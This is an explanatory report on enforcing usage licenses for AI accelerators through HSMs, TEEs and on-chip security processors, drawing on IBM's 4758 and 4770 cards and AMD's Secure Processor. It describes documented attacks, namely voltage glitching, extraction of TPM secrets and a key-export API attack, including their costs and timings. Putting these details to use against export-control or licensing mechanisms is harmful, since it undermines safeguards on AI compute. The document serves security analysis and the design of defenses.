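# Hardware security modules, trusted execution environments and the enforcement of usage licenses on AI accelerators

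## What a chip must do to enforce a license against its own owner

An AI accelerator is a processor specialized for the arithmetic behind neural networks, such as Nvidia's H100, a graphics processor (GPU) for data centers. A usage license for an accelerator is a digitally signed message that permits one particular chip to do a limited amount of work or to run for a limited time. If the license runs out before a valid new one arrives, the chip should halt, or at least slow down, even though its owner wants it to keep running. The license issuer, which could be a regulator or the chipmaker, holds the private key that signs the messages.

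Interest in such licenses grew largely out of export control. The United States restricts exports of its most advanced accelerators, but smugglers get some of them past the restrictions. *Secure, Governable Chips*, published in January 2024 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, suggests moving part of the enforcement onto the chips. It argues that an on-chip license would help where the owner had obtained the chip in breach of an export agreement. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues for a wider use, since countries that agreed on limits to AI development could have more confidence in each other's compliance if the chips enforced the limits.

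Engineers can build the check with two kinds of hardware. Dedicated security processors range from standalone hardware security modules (HSMs) to tiny cores inside larger chips. Trusted execution environments (TEEs) isolate some code on the main cores from everything else that runs there. Both are mature products. However, hardware security has mostly protected users' secrets from intruders, as O'Gara and colleagues point out, whereas under a usage license the user may be the attacker.

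Suppose a company abroad buys a rack of accelerators, each licensed for ninety days of use. The issuer then learns that the company has resold part of the shipment, and it does not renew the licenses when they expire. The company still has the remaining hardware. It can disconnect the network, put a board on a laboratory bench, supply abnormal voltages, and rewrite the memory that stores the firmware (the low-level software that starts and runs the device). If it destroys one board, it can try again on another.

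### Why the default has to be "off"

The issuer cannot count on ordering such a chip to stop. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) explains that there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown place, behind physical shielding, with no internet connection. Even when the chip is online, its owner controls the network connection and can block the signal.

The scheme therefore has to be a dead man's switch, in which the chip runs only while it keeps receiving permission. This gives the owner a reason to keep messages flowing instead of blocking them. The channel can be crude, and Petrie allows for satellite links and even for people carrying storage devices back and forth by hand. This arrangement is usually called offline licensing. Petrie's earlier paper, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024),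 describes it as disabling AI chips unless they hold an up-to-date license from a regulator.

Besides the license, such a scheme needs a meter to count usage and a throttle to stop or slow the chip when the licensed amount runs out. The meter could count hours, clock cycles, arithmetic operations or bytes moved to memory. To count hours, a chip without a network connection has to keep its own time, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that an attacker might slow its clock by changing the temperature or interfering with the power supply. A meter that counts work doesn't need to keep time, but it lets an owner stockpile licenses and use them all at once.

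Disabling chips by default also puts honest owners at risk. If the link to the issuer fails for long enough, their chips stop too, so Petrie suggests licenses that last for days and emergency channels for delivering new ones. In the worst case, every copy of the issuer's signing keys is destroyed, which would permanently disable every licensed chip. To guard against this, Petrie suggests keeping encrypted backups of the keys in several places.

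### The parts of a license check

The chip must first check a license's digital signature. The issuer signs each license with a private key, and the chip verifies the signature with the matching public key, which cannot produce signatures. The owner gains nothing by reading the public key off the chip, but must not be able to replace it with their own, because they could then sign their own licenses. Each license must also carry the identity number of the chip it is for. Otherwise the owner could use one chip's license on many others.

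The public key and the identity number must be stored where nobody can rewrite them. Designers can wire the key into the circuit at the factory or use eFuses. An eFuse is a bit that can be written only once, because a pulse of current permanently changes a tiny element on the chip. Chips use eFuses for keys, identities and counters. A row of fuses works as a counter that can only go up, because the chip burns them one after another. This is a slow and wasteful way to count, but it works for licenses because they arrive rarely. Petrie estimates that 2,000 bits would be enough for one license a day for five years. Petrie also notes that writing the bits takes a high voltage supplied from elsewhere, so an attacker who disables that supply might freeze the count.

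A signature alone does not show that a license is new, so an owner could record a valid license and feed it to the chip again every morning. One defense is to put a serial number on each license and have the chip accept only numbers higher than the last. Another is a nonce, a number used only once. The chip generates a random nonce and sends it with its license request, and the issuer signs a license that is valid only for that nonce. The chip will then reject a license issued for an earlier nonce.

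Chance repeats are not a practical concern if the nonces are long enough. Petrie supposes a million chips with a thousand checking circuits each, every circuit taking two licenses a day for five years. That comes to about 3.65 × 10¹² licenses (the paper gives 36 × 10¹², an error that does not affect the argument). A 128-bit nonce has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so the chance that a new nonce matches any earlier one is around 10⁻²⁶. The greater risk is that an owner could make the random number generator more likely to repeat nonces, which would make old licenses valid again. Petrie would therefore combine several independent sources of randomness.

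License enforcement depends on the chip running the code the issuer expects. Secure boot provides for this at startup. Code fixed in the hardware runs first, and each later piece of firmware runs only if its signature is valid. Without secure boot, the owner could install firmware that skips the license check. O'Gara and colleagues observe that secure boot is already an extreme kind of throttle, since a chip with the wrong firmware does not start at all. But secure boot establishes only who signed the firmware, and only at startup. A license check must also repeat while the chip is working, or an owner could avoid later checks by never rebooting.

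Secure boot also leaves an important gap for chips already in the field. If the maker adds the license check in a firmware update, the previous version, which has no check, still bears the maker's genuine signature, and secure boot alone would accept it. Rollback protection closes this gap with a counter that can only go up and that records the oldest version the device may load. Once the counter advances, earlier firmware no longer starts. The same counter blocks versions with known bugs. If the maker did not build in this protection, or if an attacker can reset the counter, the owner can go back to an earlier version without the check.

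The last part is remote attestation, in which a device sends a remote party a signed report proving its identity and what firmware it runs. The device signs the report with its own private key, and the remote party checks the signature against a register of genuine devices. Before granting a license, an issuer can use attestation to check that the chip is the one it claims to be and runs current firmware. However, an owner who extracts the key can sign reports on any computer. Attestation also does not stop a chip that sends a bad report or no report, so a separate mechanism must do that.

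### Three places to put the check

An HSM is a separate physical device that stores cryptographic keys, uses them inside its own boundary, and resists or reacts to tampering. A security processor is a small dedicated processor, on the same chip or board as the main one, that runs its own firmware and protects keys and startup. A TEE is a mode of the main processor that isolates some code and data from the rest of the machine, including its operating system. A TEE that isolates a whole virtual machine from its host is usually called a confidential virtual machine.

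| | Where it sits | What it runs | Memory in common with the main cores | Whom the design treats as hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSM | On a separate card or in its own box | Its own firmware, on some models with add-on modules | None; the host sends commands and gets results back | The host computer, and anyone who opens the casing |
| Security processor | On the same chip or board | Its own small firmware, normally signed by the chipmaker | Usually has private memory, often with access to parts of the main system | Software on the main cores, and to a varying degree the owner |
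| TEE | Inside the main processor | Ordinary programs, or a whole guest operating system | The same cores and memory chips, behind encryption or access rules | The operating system, the host's control software and its administrators |

Small size is the main argument for dedicated hardware. A device that only encrypts, decrypts, signs and checks signatures has less room for hidden flaws than one that runs arbitrary programs, and O'Gara and colleagues think its correctness is also more feasible to prove mathematically. They caution that such a device can still give a worthless answer if its inputs are false, even when it processes them perfectly. For licensing, this means that a flawless signature check does not help if the owner has tampered with the meter that feeds it.

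An HSM sits on its own card, away from the main cores, which makes it the hardest of the three to corrupt from the host. It is the natural place for the issuer's signing keys, whatever hardware the accelerator contains. But it is awkwardly placed to enable or disable someone else's accelerator, because its signal has to travel over a circuit board that the owner can rewire. A security core on the accelerator chip itself has a much shorter path to protect.

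In practice the categories overlap. Apple's Secure Enclave, the module in iPhones and MacBooks that CNAS (2024) cites as an example of highly reliable hardware, is a separate processor, yet it appears in lists of commercial TEEs. A TEE can contain a dedicated cryptographic processor to support it, as O'Gara and colleagues note, and many do. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, found that the confidential computing mode of Nvidia's H100 depends on several small microcontrollers that check firmware, handle keys and sign attestation reports. A chip that a vendor advertises for its TEE may therefore rely on a security processor for the functions that a license would use.

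### What a TEE does not guarantee

TEEs are designed for customers who want to run a program on a cloud company's machine without the company reading the data or altering the computation. They therefore protect confidentiality and integrity. Gu and colleagues describe a threat model in which the attacker may control the startup firmware, the operating system and the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines), read the host's memory, and pull the GPU out of its slot.

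Gu and colleagues exclude availability from the guarantees because an attacker who controls the host can deny service at any time. Cloud customers can tolerate this, since they lose time but no secrets if the company switches off the machine.

A usage license is entirely about availability, but with the roles reversed, since the issuer wants the machine to stop and the party controlling the host wants it to run. If an engineer put the license check in a TEE and did nothing more, isolation would keep the owner from reading or changing the check. The owner could still decline to start it, or end it when the license lapsed, and go on using the accelerator in its ordinary mode. Attestation would reveal that the check was no longer running, but only if someone were still able to request it.

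Hardware outside the TEE has to halt the accelerator unless the license check inside the TEE keeps reporting success. The owner then gains nothing by killing the TEE, because that stops the chip. The outside hardware controls the chip, and the TEE only supplies a protected place to run the code. The CNAS report proposes a similar division, using TEEs to produce trustworthy reports about what a chip has done and tying operating licenses to a dedicated security module that would be able to block the chip.

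One could narrow the gap by removing the ordinary mode. O'Gara and colleagues mention chips that would execute code only inside the TEE, though they raise the idea for better isolation rather than for licensing. The owner of such a chip could not avoid the protected environment by running code outside it. Whether the environment stopped when the license lapsed would still depend on who controlled its startup, and therefore on secure boot and the security processor.

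A TEE does support a weaker sort of license well. A company can encrypt its AI model and release the key for a limited period at a time, only to machines whose attestation report passes. The company then controls its own model on that hardware, but the accelerator's owner can still run any other model on it.

### Four questions about any lock

How well a license check holds up comes down to four questions, whichever kind of hardware it uses.

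1. Does the chip's work depend on the check?
2. Can the check tell a fresh license from a used one?
3. Does it hold against physical access?
4. Does breaking one chip open the others?

The TEE falls short on dependence, and dedicated hardware can too. If all the signatures and nonces lead to a single yes-or-no signal, the owner can ignore the cryptography and force the signal. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), which proposes "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" for chips that enforce adjustable rules, sets a standard for success. There must be no technically viable way to bypass the check, even by sophisticated physical tampering, without leaving the device permanently inoperable. To come close to that, the checking circuit has to do some of the chip's necessary work, so that removing the circuit also destroys the chip's ability to do that work. Petrie's 2025 design tries this. Even then, an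 owner might rewrite his workload to use only the parts of the chip that no check guards, so the designer has to look for such detours.

Nonces and counters mostly settle freshness, but if the chip loses its usage count when the power is cut, the owner can restore the full allowance by cutting the power before it runs out. O'Gara and colleagues suggest a capacitor that holds enough charge to save the count as the supply fails. Petrie's simpler approach starts every allowance at zero when the chip powers on, so the owner can only lose time by cutting the power. The owner then needs a new license after every restart.

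An owner with the chip on a bench, as in the opening example, can attack it physically in three broad ways. He can glitch it by disturbing its voltage or firing a laser at it at the right instant, so that a comparison comes out wrong. He can measure its power draw or electromagnetic emissions to infer secret keys. He can also edit the circuit itself with a focused ion beam, a machine that cuts and deposits material at microscopic scale. O'Gara and colleagues report that some of this equipment is getting cheaper. They distinguish three kinds of protection: tamper-resistant measures make tampering more expensive, tamper-evident measures leave traces an inspector will notice, and tamper response reacts to an attack, for example by erasing keys. Reacting requires electricity, so an unplugged chip may be unable to do so unless it has a battery.

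Makers of existing products promise little protection against a chip's owner. The CNAS report says that commercial versions are typically not designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. Gu and colleagues treat opening the chip package and probing its insides as outside the threat model for Nvidia's confidential computing, partly because such an attack is hard and may well ruin the silicon. That is a fair reason not to worry when the GPU belongs to a cloud provider guarding its reputation, but it is less reassuring when the owner has a thousand identical chips and can ruin fifty while learning how to do it.

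Petrie's stated aim is to prevent unauthorized use of 10,000 chips or more, so unlocking a single chip in a laboratory would hardly matter. The greater concern is how easily an attack can be repeated on other chips. A method that takes a month with an ion beam for every chip is a nuisance to the issuer. A firmware flaw is far worse, since anyone can copy the exploit to every chip with the same version. So is a secret key shared by a whole product line. Designs that keep only public keys on the chip avoid that last danger, and where secrets are necessary, each chip can have its own. The most damaging break would be the theft of the issuer's private key, because the thief could sign unlimited valid licenses without tampering with any chip. Petrie proposes requiring several parties to cooperate in signing and using different keys for different batches of chips.

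### Who is trying to break it

No lock meets all of these tests against every attacker, so it matters who the attacker is. The 2024 CNAS report distinguishes three contexts, and O'Gara and colleagues adopt its definitions. In a minimally adversarial context, attackers spend little and are very averse to discovery. In a covertly adversarial context, they will spend substantial sums but still want to avoid being caught. In an openly adversarial context, they will spend very significant resources and do not care who finds out. An adversary here is anyone who tries to get around the mechanism, including an otherwise respectable company dodging a rule.

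Covert attackers can be deterred. The LessWrong essay *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* takes the condition for this from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. The chance of detection times the cost of getting caught must exceed the expected gain from cheating. Suppose that secret use of a cluster is worth $100 million to a firm, and that exposure would cost it $2 billion in penalties and lost supply. Any detection chance above 5 percent then makes the expected loss larger than the gain. A breakable lock can deter such a firm if it is hard to break without leaving marks and someone inspects it. The CNAS report accordingly treats tamper-evidence as a sensible intermediate stage where occasional inspections are possible.

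Against an open adversary, C is close to zero and tamper-evidence has almost no value, so the lock itself must resist attack for as long as the chips are worth using. Petrie's threat model covers both covert and open adversaries. Its primary attacker is a clandestine, non-state project with around $1 billion and real hardware expertise. In its more ambitious version, the attacker is a state that attacks the chips openly and may have helped design or make them.

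An owner with physical access to the chip could be a covert or an open adversary. A company that has a business to protect and is subject to inspections is a covert adversary at most. If the same accelerators are smuggled into a country that admits no inspectors, the new owner has little to lose from discovery, so the license issuer has to plan for an open adversary even though the smuggling itself was secret.

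## IBM's cryptographic coprocessors: a tamper-responding device beside the host

In the 1980s, IBM's Abyss project tried to design hardware that would prevent software piracy, where the most likely attacker is the machine's owner. Dyer, Lindemann, Perez and colleagues trace the company's later security cards back to that work in *Building the IBM 4758 Secure Coprocessor* (2001). The 4758, a card that plugs into an ordinary computer, went on sale in August 1997, and banks used it to hold the cryptographic keys for their cash machines. IBM still sells its descendants. The latest, the 4770, is available for IBM's z16 and z17 mainframes and some x64 servers.

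### A sealed computer with a short memory

The card is a complete small computer. *Building a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor* (Smith and Weingart, 1998) describes the first model, which had a 66 MHz 486 processor, 4 megabytes of working memory, 2 megabytes of flash and read-only memory, encryption circuits, a random number generator and a clock. It kept its secrets in 8.5 kilobytes of static memory. A small battery powered this memory while the card was unplugged, and cutting the power erased its contents.

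The packaging is designed to detect an intrusion in time for the device to respond. IBM wraps the board in several layers of flexible sheet that carry a grid of fine conductors, then embeds the wrapped board in a potting compound. The conductors are non-metallic and closely resemble the compound, so an attacker who drills or dissolves a way in can hardly find them and will very probably disturb them. A monitoring circuit reacts to a break, a short, a change in conductivity or contact between two layers. The only cable to the outside leaves through the folds of the wrapping, so the wrapping needs no hole for a connector.

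When the circuit detects an intrusion, it connects the memory's supply line to ground. It also isolates the data, address and control lines, because current entering through them could preserve the contents. This erases the secrets without running any software, and the card holds the rest of its electronics in reset. The battery that preserves the secrets also powers the sensors, so unplugging the card does not disable them.

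An attacker might try to stop the card from erasing its secrets. Static memory can keep its data at low temperatures even with its power supply shorted to ground, and ionizing radiation can have the same effect. The card therefore erases its secrets if it gets too cold or detects significant radiation. It also treats excess voltage as tampering, and it blocks clock signals with missing or extra pulses, which attackers commonly use to make a processor misbehave.

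Such sensors also react to accidents. Smith and Weingart acknowledge that cold storage or a badly done battery change will wipe a card that nobody has attacked, and that reviving wiped cards risks readmitting modified ones. For the 4770, IBM specifies storage at 1 to 60 °C and transit at −34 °C or above, and warns that conditions outside its limits can leave the card permanently inoperable. One cold night in a warehouse could ruin a whole shipment of accelerators with the same sensors, a much larger loss than the single card a bank might have to replace.

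The card's software has four layers: a small loader in read-only memory, a larger loader in flash, an operating system and an application. Each layer has an owner with a signing key, and the card loads new code into a layer only if that owner, or in an emergency the owner of the layer below, has signed for it. A hardware lock protects the lower layers from the upper ones. It advances like a ratchet as control passes to less trusted code, and only a reset moves it back, so a bug in the application cannot rewrite the loader or read its secrets.

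At the factory, each card generates its own key pair, and IBM signs a certificate for the public key. The card can then perform remote attestation, which IBM called outbound authentication. Because the keys are unique to each card, an attacker who extracts one card's secrets does not learn the secrets of any other card.

Data inside the card travels over an internal bus that the host cannot reach, and the host starts every exchange by sending a command and waiting for the reply. The commands let the host use a key without access to its plaintext, for example to decrypt a message or check a PIN. In one of the 4770's operating modes, most keys are stored outside the card, encrypted under a wrapping key that the card holds. The newer card also runs two pairs of processors in lockstep and compares their results every cycle. IBM lists this as a reliability feature, but it should also hinder glitching,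 since an attacker would have to cause the same error in both processors of a pair at the same instant.

### What a Level 4 certificate covers

Buyers cannot inspect a sealed card, so they rely on certification. FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, has four levels, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issues certificates after an accredited laboratory has tested a product. Level 1 requires correct cryptography but no special physical protection, and Level 2 adds seals or coatings that show tampering. At Level 3 the module must have a strong enclosure and erase its keys when somebody opens it. At Level 4 it must detect penetration from any direction, and the tests include abnormal voltage and temperature.

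Smith, Perez and colleagues report in *Validating a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor* that the 4758 earned the first Level 4 certificate ever issued. A device's overall rating can be no higher than its lowest rating in any area. Cryptsoft's *Certificate 117* records that a sister model reached Level 4 in most areas but only Level 3 in physical security, and so got Level 3 overall. For comparison, *Cryptographic Testing*, by the testing laboratory atsec, lists a Level 1 rating for a security core that AMD builds into a processor chip.

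The Level 4 rating does not confirm IBM's claim that the 4770 is protected against side-channel attacks. The certificates for the 4769 and the 4770 both mark "Mitigation of Other Attacks" as not applicable, and the older version of the standard, FIPS 140-2, placed power analysis under that heading. Smith and Weingart themselves wrote that no provably tamper-proof system exists and that physical security would remain a race between attackers and defenders. They also distrusted tamper evidence, because they feared that a skilled attacker could open a device, modify it and reassemble it well enough to fool trained analysts. That is a problem for the CNAS proposal to rely on tamper evidence and occasional inspections as an intermediate stage.

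NIST is moving certification from FIPS 140-2 to its successor, FIPS 140-3, which it approved in 2019. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* describes few major technical changes, though the consultancy Encryption Consulting notes that the higher levels now include tests against non-invasive attacks such as power analysis. NIST stopped accepting 140-2 submissions for new certificates in April 2022 and scheduled the remaining 140-2 certificates to move to its historical list on 22 September 2026. NIST's *Certificate #4079* (2021), for the 4769, is now on that list, and NIST gives sunsetting as the reason, not any new weakness. NIST's *Certificate #4558* (2023), for one of the 4770's two firmware versions, had a sunset date of 21 September 2026. Both versions were still under review for 140-3 in NIST's *Modules In Process List* of 30 November 2026. Agencies may still buy historical modules for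 existing systems, but NIST allowed their use in new systems only until the September deadline.

### How the keys came out through the front door

Banks ran IBM's Common Cryptographic Architecture (CCA) software on the 4758. It gave the host a large set of commands for creating, importing, combining and exporting keys. In 2001 Mike Bond of Cambridge University published *Attacks on Cryptoprocessor Transaction Sets*, and he and Ross Anderson covered the subject more broadly in *API-Level Attacks on Embedded Systems*. (An API, or application programming interface, is the set of commands a program offers to other programs.) Clayton and Bond (2003) then combined several CCA flaws into a working attack on the PIN derivation key in a simulated bank. A thief with this key can calculate customers' PINs.

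Clayton and Bond (2001), in *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758*, report that they got the card to export all its DES and 3DES keys. DES is an old cipher whose 56-bit keys are short enough to find by trying every one. Triple DES (3DES) chains DES operations under two or three keys, which puts a direct search out of reach. By issuing commands in an order IBM had not foreseen, Clayton and Bond reduced the search for a 3DES key to searches of single-DES size, which they ran on an off-the-shelf board with a programmable chip.

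The attack used only commands that the card accepted and did not involve opening the package, so the sensors had nothing to detect. It required an insider with access to the card, but he could act alone, although the card's rules were supposed to prevent anyone from getting the keys without accomplices. Clayton told Finextra, in *students crack bank security systems*, that a crooked bank manager could repeat the work in about two days.

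The 4758's Level 4 certificate had never covered CCA, the software at fault. Cryptsoft's copy of the certificate lists "Miniboot Layers 0 and 1", the two loaders, and CCA ran in the layers above them. Buyers could easily miss this. Smith (2002) complained in *Secure peripheral cards* that IBM's product pages made it hard to distinguish the device from the CCA software.

The episode also weakens the claim that breaking one card exposes no others. The claim holds when the attacker drills into a card, but a flaw in the command set, like any firmware flaw, is present in every card that runs the same software. IBM now advertises "refined key typing", meaning stricter labels on what each key may do, to block attacks that misuse the key-management functions. A license scheme can avoid much of this risk by offering very few commands, because physical protection does not stop an attacker from exploiting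 a flawed command.

### Why the card cannot stop the accelerator

Suppose the issuer had put a card like the 4770 in every server of the rack from the opening example. The card could verify a license, generate nonces, keep a usage count in battery-backed memory and check its own clock. Dyer and colleagues mention that customers used the 4758 for metering, among other things. When the ninety days ran out, the card could refuse to sign or decrypt anything and erase its own keys.

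The accelerators in the neighboring slots would go on working. They do not need the card's keys, and the card cannot halt them because it only responds to commands from a host that the owner controls. The owner could also pull the card out of the server. Its tamper response protects its secrets, but an owner who only wants to keep his accelerators running does not need those secrets.

Smith and Weingart advised software developers to run the critical part of a program inside the card, so that a pirate who copied the rest would have an incomplete program. In AI work the critical part is the arithmetic, which cannot move into the card. The 4770 draws at most about 23 watts, while an H100 draws as much as 700, and Dyer and colleagues found that even the 4758's sealed package made heat hard to remove. (Some designs for future accelerators try to seal the accelerator itself.) The alternative is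 to make the accelerator depend on a secret that only the card can supply.

The card could hold the decryption key for the accelerator's firmware, which would be useless while encrypted, and release the key at each start as long as the license was valid. However, the owner can probe the circuit board, record the key once and replay it at every later start. To prevent this, the accelerator would have to send a fresh nonce, and the card would have to reply with a message bound to that nonce and to the accelerator's identity, encrypted so that no other device could read it. As under any license scheme, the accelerator would also need rollback protection and repeated checks while running.

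By this point the accelerator has its own identity, protected key storage, random number generator, rollback protection and throttle, so it could check a license directly from the issuer. The external card would still provide a well-protected meter. It could also grant permissions on the issuer's behalf for a few minutes at a time while needing only an occasional license itself, which might suit a site with poor communications. But the card would not make the accelerator any harder to attack, and an owner trying to evade the license would attack the accelerator instead of the card.

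### Guarding the key that signs the licenses

An HSM fits far better at the issuer's end, because the party holding it there wants it to work. The attackers are burglars, network intruders and dishonest staff, much as in a bank. Clayton and Bond note that such devices already protect the keys of certification authorities and the networks that dispense credit for prepayment electricity meters. Prepaid electricity closely resembles a usage license, because the company issues credit and a meter on the customer's premises enforces it.

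The signing key should never leave the HSM, but an insider who can send commands to the HSM can still have it sign a valid license for a smuggled chip. The issuer therefore has to control each use of the key as well as its storage. On the 4770, IBM's EP11 firmware accepts administrative commands only when M of N administrators have signed them. That rule governs changes to the card and would not by itself stop one authorized operator from requesting licenses. IBM also supports custom functions that run inside the card's secure module. An issuer could write one that signs licenses only after several officers approve the list of chips, caps the number per day and records each request in an audit log. The issuer could also divide the key into shares held in separate devices, so that no single device can produce a signature.

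A quorum also balances the risk of theft against the risk of loss. Suppose five officers each have an independent 5 percent chance of having their credentials stolen during the life of the chips. If any one of them could sign alone, the chance of a compromise would be about 23 percent. If three of the five must cooperate, the chance falls to about 0.12 percent, and the officers can still sign after accidentally losing any two credentials. The assumption of independence is optimistic, since a single bribery campaign or a flaw in the officers' shared equipment could compromise several of them at once.

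Backups matter more for an HSM than for most computers, because the device erases its key after a false tamper alarm just as it does during a real attack. IBM's cards can clone the wrapping key to another card and export a card's state in protected form. Each copy gives attackers another target, so making or restoring the backups that Petrie recommends should also require the quorum's approval.

Petrie proposes using a different key for each batch of chips, which limits the damage from any one theft. If a million chips are divided into a hundred batches, one stolen key unlocks 10,000 of them, which is about the scale of illicit use that Petrie wants to prevent. But this works only if the issuer stores the keys separately. Clayton and Bond extracted every DES and 3DES key in the card at once, and a hundred batch keys held in one HSM with a flawed interface could all be stolen together too.

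A spare key lets the issuer recover from losing its signing key, but not from having it stolen. If the issuer loses its only signing key and every backup, the whole batch of chips stops within days under Petrie's short licenses. The chipmaker can guard against this by building a second public key into each chip and keeping the matching private key in a separate vault. Owners would then have good reason to load licenses signed with the spare key. After a theft, the issuer would want to use the spare key to sign an instruction for the chips to reject the stolen one, but the owners would have to deliver it. Honest owners would do so, but owners running their chips on forged licenses would not.

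## AMD's Secure Processor: a security core on the same chip

IBM's card could not stop an accelerator because the accelerator did not depend on it. A security processor on the same chip as the main cores can control whether those cores start. AMD introduced such a processor in 2013 as the Platform Security Processor and now calls it the AMD Secure Processor (AMD-SP). Researchers have published the results of several attacks on it, which makes it a useful test of the architecture. They studied PC and server processors, not accelerators, but an accelerator maker that wanted an on-chip license check would probably build something similar.

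### The core that starts first

The AMD-SP is a small ARM processor with private memory, and it starts before the main cores. It first runs code from the boot ROM, a read-only memory fixed in the silicon at the factory. The rest of its firmware is on a flash chip on the motherboard, which the owner can rewrite, so the boot ROM code has to check whatever it loads from there.

AMD signs the firmware, which is stored on a flash chip along with the public key for checking the signature. The boot ROM contains a hash of that key, and finding a different key with the same hash is infeasible. If the key matches the hash, the AMD-SP uses it to verify the next stage of firmware. That stage sets up the system's memory, loads the startup code for the main cores and releases them. If the check fails, the main cores never start.

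A license issuer could use this sequence by having the firmware require a valid license before it releases the main cores. The release signal would never cross a circuit board. The security core would also need a way to halt cores that are already running.

The factory also burns secrets into fuses on each chip, and a cryptographic unit inside the AMD-SP derives keys from them. The AMD-SP uses some of these keys to manage memory encryption and attestation for AMD's confidential virtual machines. Others protect a firmware version of the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a standard component that stores keys and records what software a machine started. Windows 11 requires a TPM, and many laptops have only the firmware version.

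Putting a TPM on the main chip makes it harder to eavesdrop on. Jacob, Werling and colleagues (2023) note in *faulTPM* that attackers have broken separate TPM chips by listening to the wires between the TPM and the processor. A firmware TPM has no exposed wires, so listening in would require costly probing of the chip itself.

Putting the security core on the same chip also removes most of the protections that IBM's card had. The AMD-SP has no sensor mesh around it and no battery to power an alarm. It shares a supply line with other parts of the chip, and a regulator on the motherboard, which the owner can access, sets the voltage on that line.

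### One comparison, disturbed

Buhren and Krachenfels (2021), in *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, attacked the boot ROM's comparison of the key with its fingerprint. They put their own public key on the flash chip, signed their own firmware with the matching private key, and briefly lowered the supply voltage during the check. Most attempts failed, and the machine restarted. Once in several hundred tries the boot ROM accepted the false key, and the AMD-SP then ran whatever firmware the researchers had signed.

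They succeeded on server processors from all three generations that supported confidential virtual machines at the time (Zen 1, Zen 2 and Zen 3). The attack required physical access to the motherboard, a microcontroller (about $30) and a flash programmer (about $12). Preparing the Zen 3 machine took under four hours. After that, the attack ran unattended at about three seconds per attempt. The average time to a success was 13.5 minutes on the Zen 1 chip and 46.5 minutes on the Zen 3 chip. The researchers warn that successes were unevenly spaced, so these averages do not give a worst case.

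With control of the AMD-SP, the researchers could load modified firmware that decrypts the memory of a customer's virtual machine. They also extracted the keys that sign attestation reports. An attacker could buy a processor, extract its keys and use them to deceive customers of a distant data center.

AMD had tried to limit the damage from stolen attestation keys by tying them to firmware versions. For firmware version *v*, the boot ROM hashes a secret stored in the fuses 255 − *v* times, so version 10 gets 245 rounds and version 11 gets 244. Anyone who holds the secret for version 11 can hash it once more to get the secret for version 10, but nobody can run the hash backward to get the secret for version 12. AMD repeats the process for several firmware components. Someone who steals keys through a bug in old firmware therefore can't use them to attest as the version that fixes the bug.

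Buhren and Krachenfels got around this by labeling their own firmware as version 255, the highest possible. The boot ROM passed on the corresponding secrets, from which they could derive the attestation keys for every version, including those AMD had not yet released. For a license issuer this is worse than the loss of one key, because a chip broken this way can attest to any firmware forever.

The researchers suggest deriving the keys from a hash of the firmware instead of its version number. An attacker's firmware would then produce different keys, which could not be used to impersonate AMD's firmware. But every update, even one unrelated to security, would also change the keys.

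### A counter the attacker can rewrite

The 2023 study used the same weakness against the firmware TPM in AMD's Ryzen processors for PCs. Jacob and colleagues extracted the chip-unique secret behind the TPM's storage keys from Zen 2 and Zen 3 machines, including a Lenovo laptop. Their equipment cost just under $200, more than half of it for test probes that made soldering unnecessary. With practice, they needed two to three hours for a new device. Once they had a chip's secret, they could read out the same machine's TPM in about 15 minutes without disturbing the voltage again.

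A TPM limits how often someone can guess a PIN. The researchers estimate that guessing a four-digit PIN would take about three and a half days on a separate TPM chip. On the broken firmware TPM, it would take half a second, because the attacker can copy the protected data to another computer and guess there without a limit.

The AMD-SP has little permanent storage of its own, so the firmware TPM keeps its state on the motherboard's flash chip, encrypted and authenticated with keys derived from the processor's secret. Anyone who has the secret can read and modify that state. If a license meter stored its count of licensed hours the same way, an owner with the secret could set the count back to zero and re-authenticate it, and the processor would accept the new value.

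### What AMD could and could not repair

AMD can update the firmware on the flash chip but not the boot ROM, which is fixed when the processor is made. The boot ROM of Zen 1 and Zen+ processors has a programming error that lets an attacker take over the AMD-SP by putting specially prepared data on the flash chip, without disturbing the voltage. AMD corrected the error in later generations, but the chips already sold will always have it.

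The voltage attack does not depend on a programming error. Jacob and colleagues concluded that stopping it would require changes to the hardware or the boot ROM, and therefore a new generation of processors. Zen 3 blocked one way to read the secret directly, but the researchers obtained an intermediate result that worked equally well.

AMD acknowledged the 2021 findings without giving an official statement. It responded to the 2023 study in a security bulletin, *fTPM Voltage Fault Injection*, published on 8 August 2023. The bulletin rates the problem as high severity and lists affected Ryzen, Threadripper and Athlon products. AMD argues there that the attack works only on individual units and requires prolonged physical access, and that physical attacks are outside the threat model for these products. The bulletin offers no firmware fix, but suggests that computer makers investigate a defense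 using a separate security controller on the motherboard.

AMD's position is reasonable for a laptop, where the TPM protects the owner, but not for a chip that has to enforce a license. The separate controller would not help much with enforcement either, since the owner could tamper with that too.

Better defenses exist. Buhren and Krachenfels note that smartcards commonly include circuits that detect abnormal voltage, and they cite an Nvidia patent for circuits that monitor the supply of neighboring parts of a chip. Intel has added detection circuits to its own equivalent of the AMD-SP. Designers can also write the boot ROM so that it makes important checks twice and confirms that each step has run. These defenses are incomplete, because attackers can cause similar errors with electromagnetic pulses, and the researchers know of no model that covers every possible fault.

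### Apple's separate counter chip

Apple's Secure Enclave is also a security core on the main chip, with its own boot ROM and fused key. *Apple Platform Security* (Apple, 2026) describes measures directly relevant to the attacks against AMD. Circuits monitor the Enclave's voltage and clock, and are designed to keep working in conditions where the rest of the Enclave might fail. If they detect an illegal value, the Enclave's clocks stop until the next reset. Since the A13 chip, a separate Boot Monitor has also hashed the Enclave's operating system as it loads, and some of the Enclave's keys depend on that hash. Apple intends this binding to hold even if the Enclave's boot ROM has a flaw. Buhren and Krachenfels proposed a similar remedy for AMD.

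Apple also handles counters differently. Since the A12 chip, the Secure Enclave has worked with a Secure Storage Component, a device with its own read-only code, unique key and physical tamper detection. They communicate over an encrypted and authenticated link. In devices first released since autumn 2020, the component also has what Apple calls counter lockboxes, which limit passcode guesses.

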